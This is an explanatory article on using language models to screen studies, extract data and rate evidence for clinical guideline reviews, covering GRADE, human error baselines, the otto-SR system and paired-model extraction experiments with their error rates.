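# Automated evidence synthesis in clinical guidelines: error rates, GRADE judgements and human checks

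## How trial evidence becomes a clinical guideline

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for a given medical situation, such as which blood pressure to aim for, which vaccine to give at which age, or when a drug is worth its side effects. Most guidelines rest on systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine all the research on one question. Reviewers fix their method in advance, which makes it hard to pick only the trials that suit a conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that an average review takes about 67 weeks. In the past few years, researchers have begun to hand parts of the work to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text. LLMs can read and write language and carry out review tasks from written instructions. How much an LLM's error matters depends on the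 step where it happens and whether it reaches the recommendation.

### One question, from formulation to recommendation

The World Health Organization's first guideline on drug treatment for obesity in adults is a useful example because each step is on record. It covers GLP-1 drugs, which mimic a gut hormone and reduce appetite. WHO (2025) convened a panel of 18 researchers, clinicians, ethicists and people living with obesity, and began by defining the patients, drugs, comparisons and outcomes to consider. Panel members scored the importance of each candidate outcome from 1 to 9. The five critical outcomes for the main question were weight, quality of life, adverse events, major cardiovascular events and death.

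A review team from Cochrane, an international network of researchers that produces systematic reviews, then looked for trials of semaglutide. According to Cochrane's *Is semaglutide an effective weight-loss treatment for adults living with obesity*, the team searched four databases and two trial registries, most recently on 17 December 2024. A search of this kind returns many irrelevant records, so reviewers screen them to decide which meet the review's inclusion criteria. They usually read titles and abstracts first, then the full articles for the records that pass. After screening, 18 trials with 27,949 participants remained.

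The reviewers copy each trial's characteristics and results into a structured table (data extraction) and rate its risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. They then combine the trials' results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. Cochrane's *GLP-1 drugs effective for weight loss, but more independent studies needed* reports pooled weight loss of around 11% of body weight for semaglutide, about 16% for tirzepatide and 4–5% for liraglutide. It found little or no difference from placebo in major cardiovascular events, quality of life or death.

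Finally, the evidence went back to the panel. Members judged the benefits, harms and certainty of the evidence separately for each drug, then judged cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility for the drugs together. They had agreed beforehand that a 60% majority would decide if they could not reach consensus. WHO had no formal synthesis of the economic evidence, so the panel relied on a health economist among its members and on its own knowledge. The panel made a conditional recommendation, based on moderate-certainty evidence, that adults with obesity may use these drugs as long-term treatment.

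### GRADE: rating evidence, then deciding

"Conditional" and "moderate certainty" are terms from GRADE, the method that most guideline bodies use to rate how much they can trust evidence and how strongly to recommend something. More than 120 organizations have endorsed it or use it. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a range. Certainty depends on the threshold chosen, so the same trials can leave reviewers nearly certain that a drug causes some weight loss but much less certain that it causes enough to improve a patient's health.

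GRADE has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. At "high", reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate; at "very low", they think it probably differs substantially. As BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* sets out the procedure, evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then rate each outcome separately and can take off one or two levels for any of five reasons:

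- risk of bias, when flaws in the trials are serious enough to weaken confidence in the pooled result;
- inconsistency, when the trials disagree with one another;
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in the question (a laboratory value standing in for survival, say);
- imprecision, when the confidence interval is so wide that the right decision would differ between its two ends;
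- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared in print.

Less often, reviewers rate evidence up. They can do so when the effect is very large, when higher doses produce larger effects, or when any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is. (The rules for each domain come up with GRADErater and other tools that rate certainty.)

BMJ Best Practice warns that GRADE "cannot be implemented mechanically" and that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. Under the usual rule, the overall rating equals the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. In Cochrane's *Is tirzepatide an effective weight-loss treatment for adults living with obesity*, the certainty is low for adverse events that made people stop treatment, yet the obesity guideline panel chose "moderate" for the recommendation as a whole. This may well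 be defensible, because the panel was weighing three drugs and several kinds of harm together. A computer program whose rating differs from a panel's has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

Making the recommendation is a separate step, and the result is graded strong or conditional (also called weak). A strong recommendation implies that all or almost all informed people would choose the treatment, while a conditional one implies that their choices would vary. The grade depends on more than the certainty of the evidence. *WHO issues global guideline on the use of GLP-1 medicines*, a notice from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes the efficacy of the drugs as "evident". The stated reasons for a conditional recommendation are limited data on long-term safety and on stopping treatment, current prices, unprepared health systems and possible effects on equity, only some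 of which a flawless review of the trials would have resolved.

### Living reviews and living guidelines

The team's search for semaglutide trials was almost a year old when the guideline came out in December 2025, and Cochrane counted 46 studies still under way. Some of them could change the estimated effect on an outcome or the certainty of the evidence for it. Ordinary reviews are hard to keep current because someone has to notice that they are out of date, find funding and start again.

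In a living systematic review, researchers keep searching for studies and add new ones as they appear. In a living guideline, the panel also reconsiders its recommendations when the evidence changes. WHO describes its obesity guideline as living, and has left the question of what happens when patients stop taking the drugs to an update because the evidence was still emerging.

A living review therefore stays current only if each update takes less time than the interval between important trials. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, cite estimates of 0.9 minutes per reviewer to screen an abstract, 7 minutes for a full article and 53 minutes to extract its data. The 25 reviews they studied averaged about 5,600 records each. Two people screening that many abstracts would need roughly 170 hours in total before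 reading a single full article. An update covers only the new records, but the work never ends, and teams have to keep skilled people available for it. A risk peculiar to living reviews is that an extraction error made in one round stays in the table for all later rounds unless somebody goes back to that trial.

### What a language model does that older software did not

Automation of reviews is older than LLMs. Traditional machine-learning tools such as Abstrackr are classifiers, programs that learn from human-labelled examples to sort records into categories. Reviewers screen some of the records, the program learns which words are associated with inclusion, and it moves the remaining records most likely to be included to the top of the list. The later BERT models learned general patterns of language from large bodies of text before developers tuned them on labelled biomedical examples.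 They capture context better, but reviewers still use them mostly for classification and tagging passages.

An LLM needs no labelled examples. A reviewer writes the inclusion criteria in ordinary language, and the model returns "include" or "exclude" with a reason. With other instructions the same model can

- draft a search strategy for a database;
- pull sample sizes and event counts out of a trial report;
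- answer the questions of a risk-of-bias form and quote passages in support;
- write the code for a meta-analysis;
- propose a GRADE rating and draft the summary.

This breadth makes text-generating models attractive, but it also brings a new kind of error. Unlike a classifier, which can miss a trial but not invent one, these models can produce a plausible number or reference that appears in no source.

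Researchers have studied some of these tasks more than others. Harasgama mapped 222 articles on AI tools for evidence synthesis, published from 2021 to early 2025. Of these, 137 (61.7%) dealt with screening titles and abstracts, 58 (26.1%) with data extraction and 42 (18.9%) with literature searching; some covered more than one task. More than half of the articles appeared in 2024, when work on general-purpose LLMs rose steeply. Seventy of the 222 used OpenAI's GPT models or ChatGPT.

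The counts show where researchers have looked, not where the tools work well, and a scoping review does not appraise the quality of the studies it includes. The gaps may be more informative. Harasgama found no study that compared a traditional machine-learning tool with an LLM-based one, so teams had no direct evidence for choosing between them. Only one of the 222 studies was a randomized trial of a tool, and only nine reported an outcome about time or workload, although saving time is the main reason to use the tools. The search ended in February 2025, so the models in these studies are several generations behind those now in use.

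### Accuracy measures and the human baseline

Researchers score a screener, human or machine, against a reference standard, which is a set of answers they treat as correct. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of eligible studies that the screener keeps. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that it rejects. Precision is the share of correct items among those a screener or extractor returns. Suppose a search finds 1,000 records, of which 20 are eligible, and a screener keeps 100, including 18 of the 20. Its sensitivity is 18 out of 20, or 90%, its specificity is 898 out of 980, or about 92%, and its precision is 18 out of 100, or 18%.

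Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here. In the reviews that Wang and colleagues examined, about 5.5% of the records were included in the final review. A program that rejected every record would have been right about 94% of the time without finding any of the relevant ones. Some studies instead report chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa or Gwet's AC), which adjusts for the matches expected by chance.

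The reference standard usually comes from human reviewers, who make mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared individual reviewers' decisions on abstracts with the final list of included studies and found an error rate of 10.76%, ranging from about 6% to 21% across clinical areas. Many of these errors were probably unavoidable, since an abstract may omit the detail needed to decide. The rate also leaves out some of the worst errors, because a record that both reviewers wrongly reject is never counted as a mistake.

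*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomized trial on an online screening platform. People working alone missed 13% of relevant studies, while pairs missed 3%. Pairs also had lower specificity (68.7%, compared with 79.2% for single screeners), so they left more irrelevant articles to read in full. The extra reading is normally worthwhile for a review that will support a guideline, because an irrelevant article takes a few minutes to read, while a missed trial may never be found.

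*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) gives a much-quoted baseline error rate for data extraction of around 15% of extracted items, with most errors minor, such as rounding mistakes. It links to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), a review of six methodological studies that contains no overall figure of 15%. The nearest match in the review is a 2010 experiment in which extractors got a median of 13.6–15.7% of items wrong, depending on their experience, and left out a further 10–12%. In total, about a quarter of items were wrong or missing.

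The number more likely comes from *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), in which 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six articles. Error rates were 15% when two people extracted independently and then settled their differences, 16% when one extracted and the other verified, and 17% when pairs using this second method also had software that linked each item to its place in the article. In an early report of the trial, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues defined an error as an omission or an incorrect entry, judged against the answers of two investigators. The 15% therefore includes omissions, unlike the similar figure from 2010. The forms had a median of 121 items per study, so a 15% error rate means about 18 wrong or missing items per study, even with two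 people extracting the data.

Mathes and colleagues gathered mixed evidence on how minor these errors are. In one set of Cochrane reviews, the researchers who checked them found errors in half. All of the errors changed the summary results, but none changed a conclusion. In another study, researchers took two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and extracted the data again. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials was off by more than 0.1 standardized units (a common scale for comparing effects across trials). The researchers then recalculated the pooled results of ten of those meta-analyses, and seven were off by more than the same margin. "Most are minor" seems fair if it means that most errors don't change the conclusion, but the numbers can still be wrong.

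Higher error rates are also reported, but they often count something else. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports error rates of about 60–65% among 100 postgraduate students, and 40–45% after double-checking. These rates are per study rather than per item, so a model's 10% error rate per item cannot be compared with them.

### Omitted, fabricated and misweighted evidence

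For a guideline panel, it matters less how many errors a review contains than what they do to the evidence on the table.

A review can miss evidence when a search or a screener misses a trial, or when an extractor skips the table of side effects. The damage depends heavily on which trial is affected. In the semaglutide review, 16 trials with 10,041 people supplied the results up to two years, and only two trials, with 17,908 people, supplied all the later results. Losing one small trial from the 16 would probably change little, but losing one of the two would leave the long-term findings resting on a single study. Either loss would lower a sensitivity score by the same amount. An omission leaves no trace in the finished review, so the only way to find it is to search or screen again by another method.

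Evidence can also be fabricated. The clearest case is a citation to a publication that does not exist, but an event count that appears nowhere in the trial report does the same harm on a smaller scale. These errors are the easiest to expose, provided someone checks the source.

Misweighted evidence is real evidence that has more or less influence on a conclusion than its quality or relevance warrants. The manufacturer was involved in 17 of the 18 semaglutide trials. A summary that treated those trials as independent would convey too much confidence, even if it reported the pooled weight loss correctly and omitted no study. A summary that took weight loss as proof of fewer deaths would have the same problem. Checking the sources does not settle such cases, because the reported facts are correct. An expert has to judge the evidence again, and another expert may reasonably disagree.

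## otto-SR: twelve Cochrane reviews redone by language models

otto-SR is a system of language models that screens studies, extracts their data and rates their risk of bias. A team led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto built it and used it to redo the main analyses of twelve Cochrane reviews. They ended up with 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had 64. If that result holds up, even careful reviews miss a good deal of evidence, and guideline panels could have fuller reviews much sooner.

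The team's claims have changed since Cao, Arora, Cento and colleagues first posted *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* as a preprint in June 2025. In that abstract, which also appears on the project's summary page, otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, they wrote that the system redid the twelve reviews in two days, which they equated to about 12 work-years of traditional work. They concluded that LLMs can conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The newest abstract omits these claims, adds a test of risk-of-bias ratings, and discloses that two people reviewed every discrepancy in the redone reviews. Cao's conference abstract of May 2026, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, still includes the word "superhuman".

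### What each model does

The summary page sets out the workflow of the June 2025 version:

1. A user uploads the records that a database search has found.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, converts the articles from PDF to Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and tables.
3. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, screens the abstracts and then the full texts.
4. o3-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI model that reasons in steps before it answers, extracts the data.

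Statistical analysis follows. Users can let the system run by itself or have people check its work along the way. The newest version adds risk-of-bias assessment, but its screening and extraction scores are identical to those of the June 2025 version, so it presumably uses the same models for those tasks.

People still do the work before and after the models run. They choose the question, set the inclusion criteria and supply the search results, so a trial that the search missed never reaches the models. The conversion to Markdown may also introduce errors. If it shifts the columns of a table, the extraction model can copy the table accurately and still record the wrong number.

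### Four phases of testing

The first phase tested screening on 32,357 citations from five reviews, with the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening as the reference standard. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. Cao and colleagues compared it with humans they describe as graduate-level researchers, who had a sensitivity of 81.7% and a specificity of 98.1%.

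In the second phase the team scored 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. otto-SR got 93.1% of them right and the human researchers 79.7%. That is only about nine data points per study, far fewer than the median of 121 items in the extraction trial that Saldanha and colleagues ran, so the task may have been narrower than a full extraction form. At these rates a study would have 0.6 wrong data points on average with otto-SR and 1.8 with the human researchers. (Other extraction experiments, some with two models working as a pair, come up with living reviews.)

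The third phase assessed risk of bias in 345 studies from twelve reviews, and had no human comparators. The team used Gwet's AC2 to measure agreement, with 1 being perfect. otto-SR scored 0.98 with RoB 2, the usual tool for randomized trials, 0.95 with the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for observational studies, and 0.74 with QUADAS-2 for studies of diagnostic tests. Other researchers have found much lower agreement on the same kind of task.

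For the fourth phase, the team ran otto-SR on the 146,276 citations behind one issue of Cochrane reviews. They report 114 eligible studies and a median of 0 studies wrongly excluded per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. Because studies come in whole numbers, an upper quartile of 0.25 across twelve reviews means, under the usual quartile formula, that nine reviews had no studies wrongly excluded and three had at least one each, which the median doesn't show. The new meta-analyses gave a statistically significant result in two reviews where the original had none, and in one review a significant result was no longer significant.

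### Why most of the records kept are still ineligible

Sensitivity and specificity describe a screener's accuracy, but a review team also needs to know how many records the screener will keep and how many of those will be eligible. We can estimate both by applying the rates from the first phase to a hypothetical search that finds 10,000 records, 50 of them eligible.

| | At otto-SR's rates | At the human rates |
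|---|---|---|
| Eligible records kept | 48 | 41 |
| Eligible records missed | 2 | 9 |
| Ineligible records kept | 209 | 189 |
| Precision | 19% | 18% |

More than four out of five of the records kept are wrong in both columns, even though both screeners reject about 98% of the ineligible ones. The reason is that 2% of 9,950 is a much larger number than 97% of 50. If p is the share of records that are eligible, then

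precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

When 0.5% of citations are eligible, as here, otto-SR's precision is 19%. At 5.5%, the average in the reviews that Wang and colleagues studied, its precision would be 73%. In the redone Cochrane issue, 114 of 146,276 citations were eligible, which is less than 0.1%. If the first-phase rates carried over, the system would have kept about 3,070 ineligible records alongside 110 eligible ones, a precision of 3.5%.

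If the 209 ineligible records had passed only abstract screening, they would add a few days of reading, but if they had also passed full-text screening, someone would have to remove them from the analysis. The 114 studies are therefore probably what remained after people had gone through a longer list.

Missing the two studies could be harmless or serious. In a standard meta-analysis, each trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error. Leaving out a trial with weight w, when the weights add up to W, moves the pooled estimate by w / (W − w) times the gap between that estimate and the trial's result. A missed trial therefore shifts the estimate more when it is large or disagrees with the others. Even if the estimate barely moves, leaving out a trial makes it less precise, which can also matter.

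Suppose a meta-analysis pools five small trials, each with an effect of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.30, and one large trial with an effect of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.10. The pooled effect is 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. Removing one of the small trials barely changes the interval, which then runs from 0.07 to 0.40. Without the large trial, the estimate only falls to 0.20, but the interval widens to between −0.06 and 0.46. The result is no longer significant, and a GRADE assessor could well lower the certainty rating by one level for imprecision.

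A screener is also less likely to miss a study in a small review, because there are fewer to find. The 114 studies average nine or ten per review. If misses are independent, a screener with 96.7% sensitivity would miss at least one study in about 27% of reviews that size, which fits the three out of twelve inferred from the quartiles. At the human sensitivity of 81.7%, the figure would be about 85%.

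### How far the comparison with people holds

The best argument for otto-SR is that its sensitivity, at 96.7%, was higher than the human researchers', while its specificity was within 0.2 points of theirs. High sensitivity alone would prove little, because any screener can catch more eligible studies by keeping more of everything. In the redone reviews, the team also found studies that the published reviews lacked. A system with these error rates would be very attractive for living reviews, which repeat the same screening every few months.

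The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison, and whether a tool counts as "superhuman" depends heavily on that baseline. Cao's conference abstract describes it as a "traditional dual human workflow", which should be a strong form of human screening, yet it missed 18% of the eligible studies. Pairs in the randomized trial of abstract screening missed only 3%, and otto-SR would have about the same sensitivity as a pair that good. Elicit, which sells a rival tool, reports 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity for two human reviewers in full-text screening, only slightly below the 99.5% and 70% it reports for its own model.

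The human score may be low partly because the human reviewers had not planned the reviews. They applied other people's criteria to a question those people had chosen, and were scored against those people's decisions. The original authors know what they meant by "usual care" or "adults with diabetes", but an outsider has to guess. otto-SR had no part in planning the reviews either. The team also scored against the final list of included studies, so losses at the abstract and full-text stages could add up, while the randomized trial looked only at abstracts. The 15-point gap seems to be good evidence that the system applies written criteria better than newcomers to a review do, but much weaker evidence that it would beat the people who planned the review.

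The reference standard for screening has another problem. If Cochrane authors can overlook many eligible studies, as the fourth phase suggests, then the original reviewers' decisions used in the first phase are probably incomplete too, and a screener that correctly kept an overlooked study would have been marked wrong. The size of this effect depends on how many of the 50 extra studies the original authors overlooked, because the team also updated the reviews and some of those studies may have been published later. In June 2025 the team estimated that the original authors had "likely missed" a median of 2.0 studies per review (interquartile range 1 to 6.5). The newest abstract gives only the totals.

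For extraction and risk of bias, the team built the reference standards by blinded adjudication of the original reviews' entries. This is better than treating the published tables as the truth, because a tool that is right where the table is wrong can be scored as correct. It can still overstate a tool's accuracy if adjudicators look only at disagreements, because any mistake the tool shares with the original review then counts as correct.

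The numbers also come from the people who built the system. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a competing pipeline, concedes that otto-SR "has demonstrated that its pipeline works", while its own is so far an architecture that could work. It cautions that the otto-SR paper is a preprint, has no cost data and relies on a language model to judge the outputs. It also wrongly attributes the 96.7% and 93.1% to the twelve Cochrane reviews; those figures come from the first two phases, which used other reviews. A librarian writing in UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* could not assess the tool in July 2025 for lack of access, and describes it as still unreleased in 2026.

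Outside testing matters for other tools as well as otto-SR. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, found that good reported performance rarely comes with verifiable safeguards. Cochrane has begun independent tests in real reviews, but of two other tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge.

For the meta-analyses that gained or lost significance, the models did the screening and extraction, and two people verified the outputs before the team ran the final analyses. The fourth phase therefore shows what the system can do with human checking, but provides little evidence of what would have happened if its raw output had gone straight into a meta-analysis. It's also hard to see how the "two days" of the June 2025 version could include dual human review of every discrepancy. A change of significance in three reviews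 also doesn't mean that three recommendations would change, because a result near the significance threshold can cross it after a tiny shift, and guideline panels also consider the size and certainty of an effect.

### An earlier test on 23 Cochrane reviews

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) tested only abstract screening, with older models but in more detail. The team took all 23 reviews from one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library, repeated the searches and ran the records through six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Each prompt contained the review's criteria, a title and an abstract, without worked examples, and the models answered "include" or "exclude".

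Sanghera and colleagues began with a subset of 800 records, comprising every included study and 23 randomly chosen exclusions per review. Three human researchers screened the same records. The best of them reached a sensitivity of 77.5%, close to the human score in the otto-SR study, and in both cases the humans were repeating reviews they had not planned. The best model reached 100%. Prompt wording made a big difference. As the prompts leaned more heavily towards inclusion, sensitivity rose and precision tended to fall. GPT-3.5 missed no included studies when given a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion.

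Then they ran the best combinations of model and prompt on all 119,695 records. Sensitivity stayed between 75.6% and 100%, but precision, which had reached 92.7% on the small set, dropped to between 0.4% and 9.6%. It dropped because the small set already contained all the eligible studies, so the full set added only ineligible ones, and the share of eligible records fell from about a third to well under 1%. A tool's advertised precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test records were eligible.

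The team also combined screeners in two ways. In series, a record is kept only if both screeners include it, which raises precision but lets either one exclude an eligible study. In parallel, one "include" is enough, so an eligible study is lost only when both screeners miss it. Sixty-six parallel combinations had perfect sensitivity on the 800 records, 60 of them pairs of models and six a model with a person. Their best precision was 45.8%, a modest gain over the roughly 34% from keeping all 800 records. On the full set, the highest precision was 14.5%, and the combinations cut the screening workload by 38% to 99%.

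These results support using a model as a second screener beside a person, where its mistakes only add reading and it can catch records the person missed. They give less support to letting one model exclude records alone. Performance varied a lot between reviews, and Sanghera and colleagues recommend testing a model on the review's subject before trusting it unsupervised. They also left out 8,604 records that had no abstract, which a real review team would still have to assess.

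### Screening with newer models

Results from newer models since late 2025 are better on the whole, but they still vary widely.

*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) compared several models on the same records. In one review, GPT-5-mini kept all 63 eligible studies, while Claude Sonnet kept 33, with a specificity of 94%. Such a large gap between two capable models probably has less to do with understanding than with how readily each one includes records. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes an older comparison that fits this explanation and shows that a more capable model is not always a safer screener. On two reviews, GPT-4 rejected far more of the ineligible records than GPT-3.5 did, but its sensitivity was lower, at 81% against 90% on one review and 88% against 96% on the other.

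The same paper covers a 2026 test of two more recent models. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an accuracy of 91% and an F1 score of 81.6%, at a twenty-fifth of GPT-5.2's cost per abstract. Neither score shows how many eligible studies it missed. F1 is a kind of average of precision and sensitivity, so a screener with 97% sensitivity and 70% precision gets the same score, about 81%, as one with 70% sensitivity and 97% precision. Only the first would be acceptable for a guideline, because the second would miss 30% of eligible studies.

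*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, published in April 2026, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can screen many records in a single request without a substantial loss of performance. Gemini maintained its performance across the widest range of batch sizes and suited work where sensitivity matters most, while GPT-5 was better at rejecting ineligible records. Elicit reports 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity for its own abstract screening. Its sensitivity is close to otto-SR's, but it produces more than three times as many false positives. As with otto-SR, these figures come from the tool's developer.

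Tests with a realistic share of eligible records are more useful to a guideline team. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (August 2026) used five reviews. The largest had 20 eligible studies among 3,966 records, almost exactly the proportion in the hypothetical above. In title and abstract screening, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, depending on the review, and cut the workload by 65% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut the workload by up to 99% but kept only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. In a review with 20 eligible studies, keeping 90% means losing two, and the worked example shows the effect of losing one.

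Smaller models that a team can run on its own computers have had mixed results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review from September 2026, Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the eligible studies in a hand-labelled sample and Llama 4 Scout found 80%, so the reviewers did not let either model exclude records on its own. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review from October 2026, is also cautious about LLMs that search or screen independently, but it bases this on a small number of studies.

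A more promising approach is to let models decide only when they all agree. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (June 2026), three models screened each record independently, and people handled the records on which the models disagreed. Across six datasets, this did better than a single model or a majority vote. In the proposed workflow, people first label a sample of records to check that the models perform well enough on that review. This check matters because all three models can make the same mistake, and people never see a study that all three reject.

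## Two models as two reviewers: extracting data for living reviews

Agreement between two models should be stronger evidence of a correct answer in data extraction than in screening. Screening has only two possible answers, so two careless screeners will often agree by luck. When two models extract a number or a phrase and both are wrong, their answers will rarely match unless something in the article misleads them both. Review teams already rely on this when two reviewers independently extract data from the same trial.

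*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (Khan, Ayub and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in the roles of both reviewers. The researchers took a published living review of first-line treatments for one form of metastatic prostate cancer, which covered 10 trials in 22 publications, and chose 23 variables describing the trials, patients and outcomes. They refined their instructions to the models on five publications and tested them on the other 17. The models were GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, in the versions available in April 2024. Both are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but the distribution of their errors is still relevant because newer models show a similar pattern.

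### Extract, compare, criticize

Each model received the text of a publication in overlapping chunks, plus images of the pages with tables and figures, and answered without seeing the other's work. The team then compared the answers. Numbers had to match exactly, but wording could differ if experts judged the meaning to be the same. When answers did not match, each model received the other's answer with the source passage and was told to verify it. The team suggested using a third reviewer, human or machine, for any disagreements left after this "cross-critique", but did not test adding one.

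| Answers in the test (391) | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed at once | 342 | 94% |
| Disputed at first | 49 | GPT-4-turbo 41%, Claude 3 Opus 50% |
| Agreed after cross-critique | 25 | 76% |
| Still disputed | 24 | GPT-4-turbo 18%, Claude 3 Opus 45% |

Working alone, the models were correct about 89% and 90% of the time, and the answers they agreed on were more likely to be correct. Agreement was even better at screening out fabricated values, which made up 0.25% of the agreed answers but 27% of GPT-4-turbo's disputed answers and 41% of Claude's.

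From these figures, we estimate that if a human adjudicator settled all 49 original disputes correctly, about 21 wrong answers would remain, all among those the models had agreed on, and accuracy would be about 95%. If the models critiqued each other first, the adjudicator would have only 24 disputes to settle, but another six or so errors would remain among the 25 newly agreed answers, which nobody would check, and accuracy would be about 93%. For a review behind a guideline, 25 extra look-ups across 17 publications seem worth doing to avoid these errors.

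### Errors that two models share

By the same arithmetic, disagreement flagged only a little over half of each model's errors. A later system, *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), from a team with some of the same members, did no better at this. *EviSearch* covers the same disease but extracts 133 items per publication and uses a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, which a hospital or university can run on its own computers. One copy of the model extracts the data by reading the whole article, including the figures, and a second does so by searching the text for relevant pages. A third copy extracts the data before seeing their answers, then adjudicates. A separate step rereads the cited page to check whether it yields the same value.

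The system reached 91.7% accuracy by itself, slightly below the 92.3% its searching copy reached alone. Its main benefit is flagging values for reviewers to check. The disputed values, plus those that the rereading step could not reproduce, made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. If a reviewer corrected every error among them, accuracy would rise to 95.2%. Only 27% of the flagged values were wrong, so the reviewer would check nearly four cells for each error found.

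Most of the remaining errors were in cells that both extractors had left empty. When Ahuja and colleagues added these cells to the human check, accuracy rose to 98.0%, but a person would then have to check 63.4% of the table. If both models leave a cell empty, the trial may not have reported the item or both models may have missed it, and a reviewer cannot tell which without opening the article.

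Pairing models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and adolescents. Both models were fully correct in 315 of 384 fields (82%). In 43 fields (11%), both were wrong or both were incomplete. In most of the incomplete cases the two models gave the same answer, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the omission. Many of these incomplete answers lacked only a detail such as the range around an average.

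The abstract states that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in the results table add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%. A reviewer who only picks the better of the two models' answers can therefore get at most 88.3% of fields fully correct, and has to go back to the article to do better.

The overlap was smaller in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which ChatGPT and Elicit made the same mistake only once and different mistakes on three other items. ChatGPT's own errors came mostly from running text and Elicit's mostly from tables, a difference that makes the tools useful as a pair. Whenever both tools got the same item wrong, the data were in a table.

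### Missing values and wrong values

The largest of these comparisons, *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026), tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on 58 trials from six meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The data the models returned were mostly correct, but they missed many values, particularly in statistical results, where recall ranged from 21% to 76% depending on the model and the method. Of about 22,200 errors, 87.8% were missing values and 10.3% were wrong values, such as a control group recorded as 32 people when the article reported 17.

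They tried three remedies. Asking a model to review its own answers raised recall by only 1.8% on average. Merging the answers of all three models raised it by 5.9%. Prompts customised to each meta-analysis did best, raising recall by 14.8% at a cost of 0.8% in precision. For the trials on bone metabolism, for instance, the customised prompt named the three skeletal sites and four blood markers to look for. The gain is unsurprising, since a generic request for "relevant" outcomes leaves the model to guess which ones the reviewers want. (Gemini did the scoring, including of its own answers, but human reviewers who checked 900 of its verdicts agreed with 96% of them.)

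A model given a precise definition of every item is more likely to answer, but it may answer wrongly. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, developed such definitions on 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia and tested them on five trials from an updated search, which is close to what a living review would need. Accuracy on numbers was 60.4% with GPT-4o and 74.2% with o3. Their definitions of the measures imply that o3 gave the right value for 73% of the numbers it should have found, a wrong value for about 20% and no value for about 7%. The test was strict, and perhaps slightly unfair, because numbers had to match exactly and some reference values came from the trials' authors rather than the articles. Kataoka and colleagues concluded that their system could help a human reviewer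 with text items such as drug names and outcome definitions, but could not replace people for numbers.

To reduce omissions, the researchers also tested a variant in which GPT-4o extracted four items at a time and then looked again for each item it had reported missing. On ten psoriasis trials, where few values were missing, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 96.3%. On the insomnia trials, where many cells should have stayed blank, this approach scored 54.9%, compared with 72.3% for a single pass, because the model filled in nearly all of the blanks. Asking again helps when the number is in the article, but the model tends to supply one even when it isn't. A team would miss this problem if it tested a prompt only on well-reported trials.

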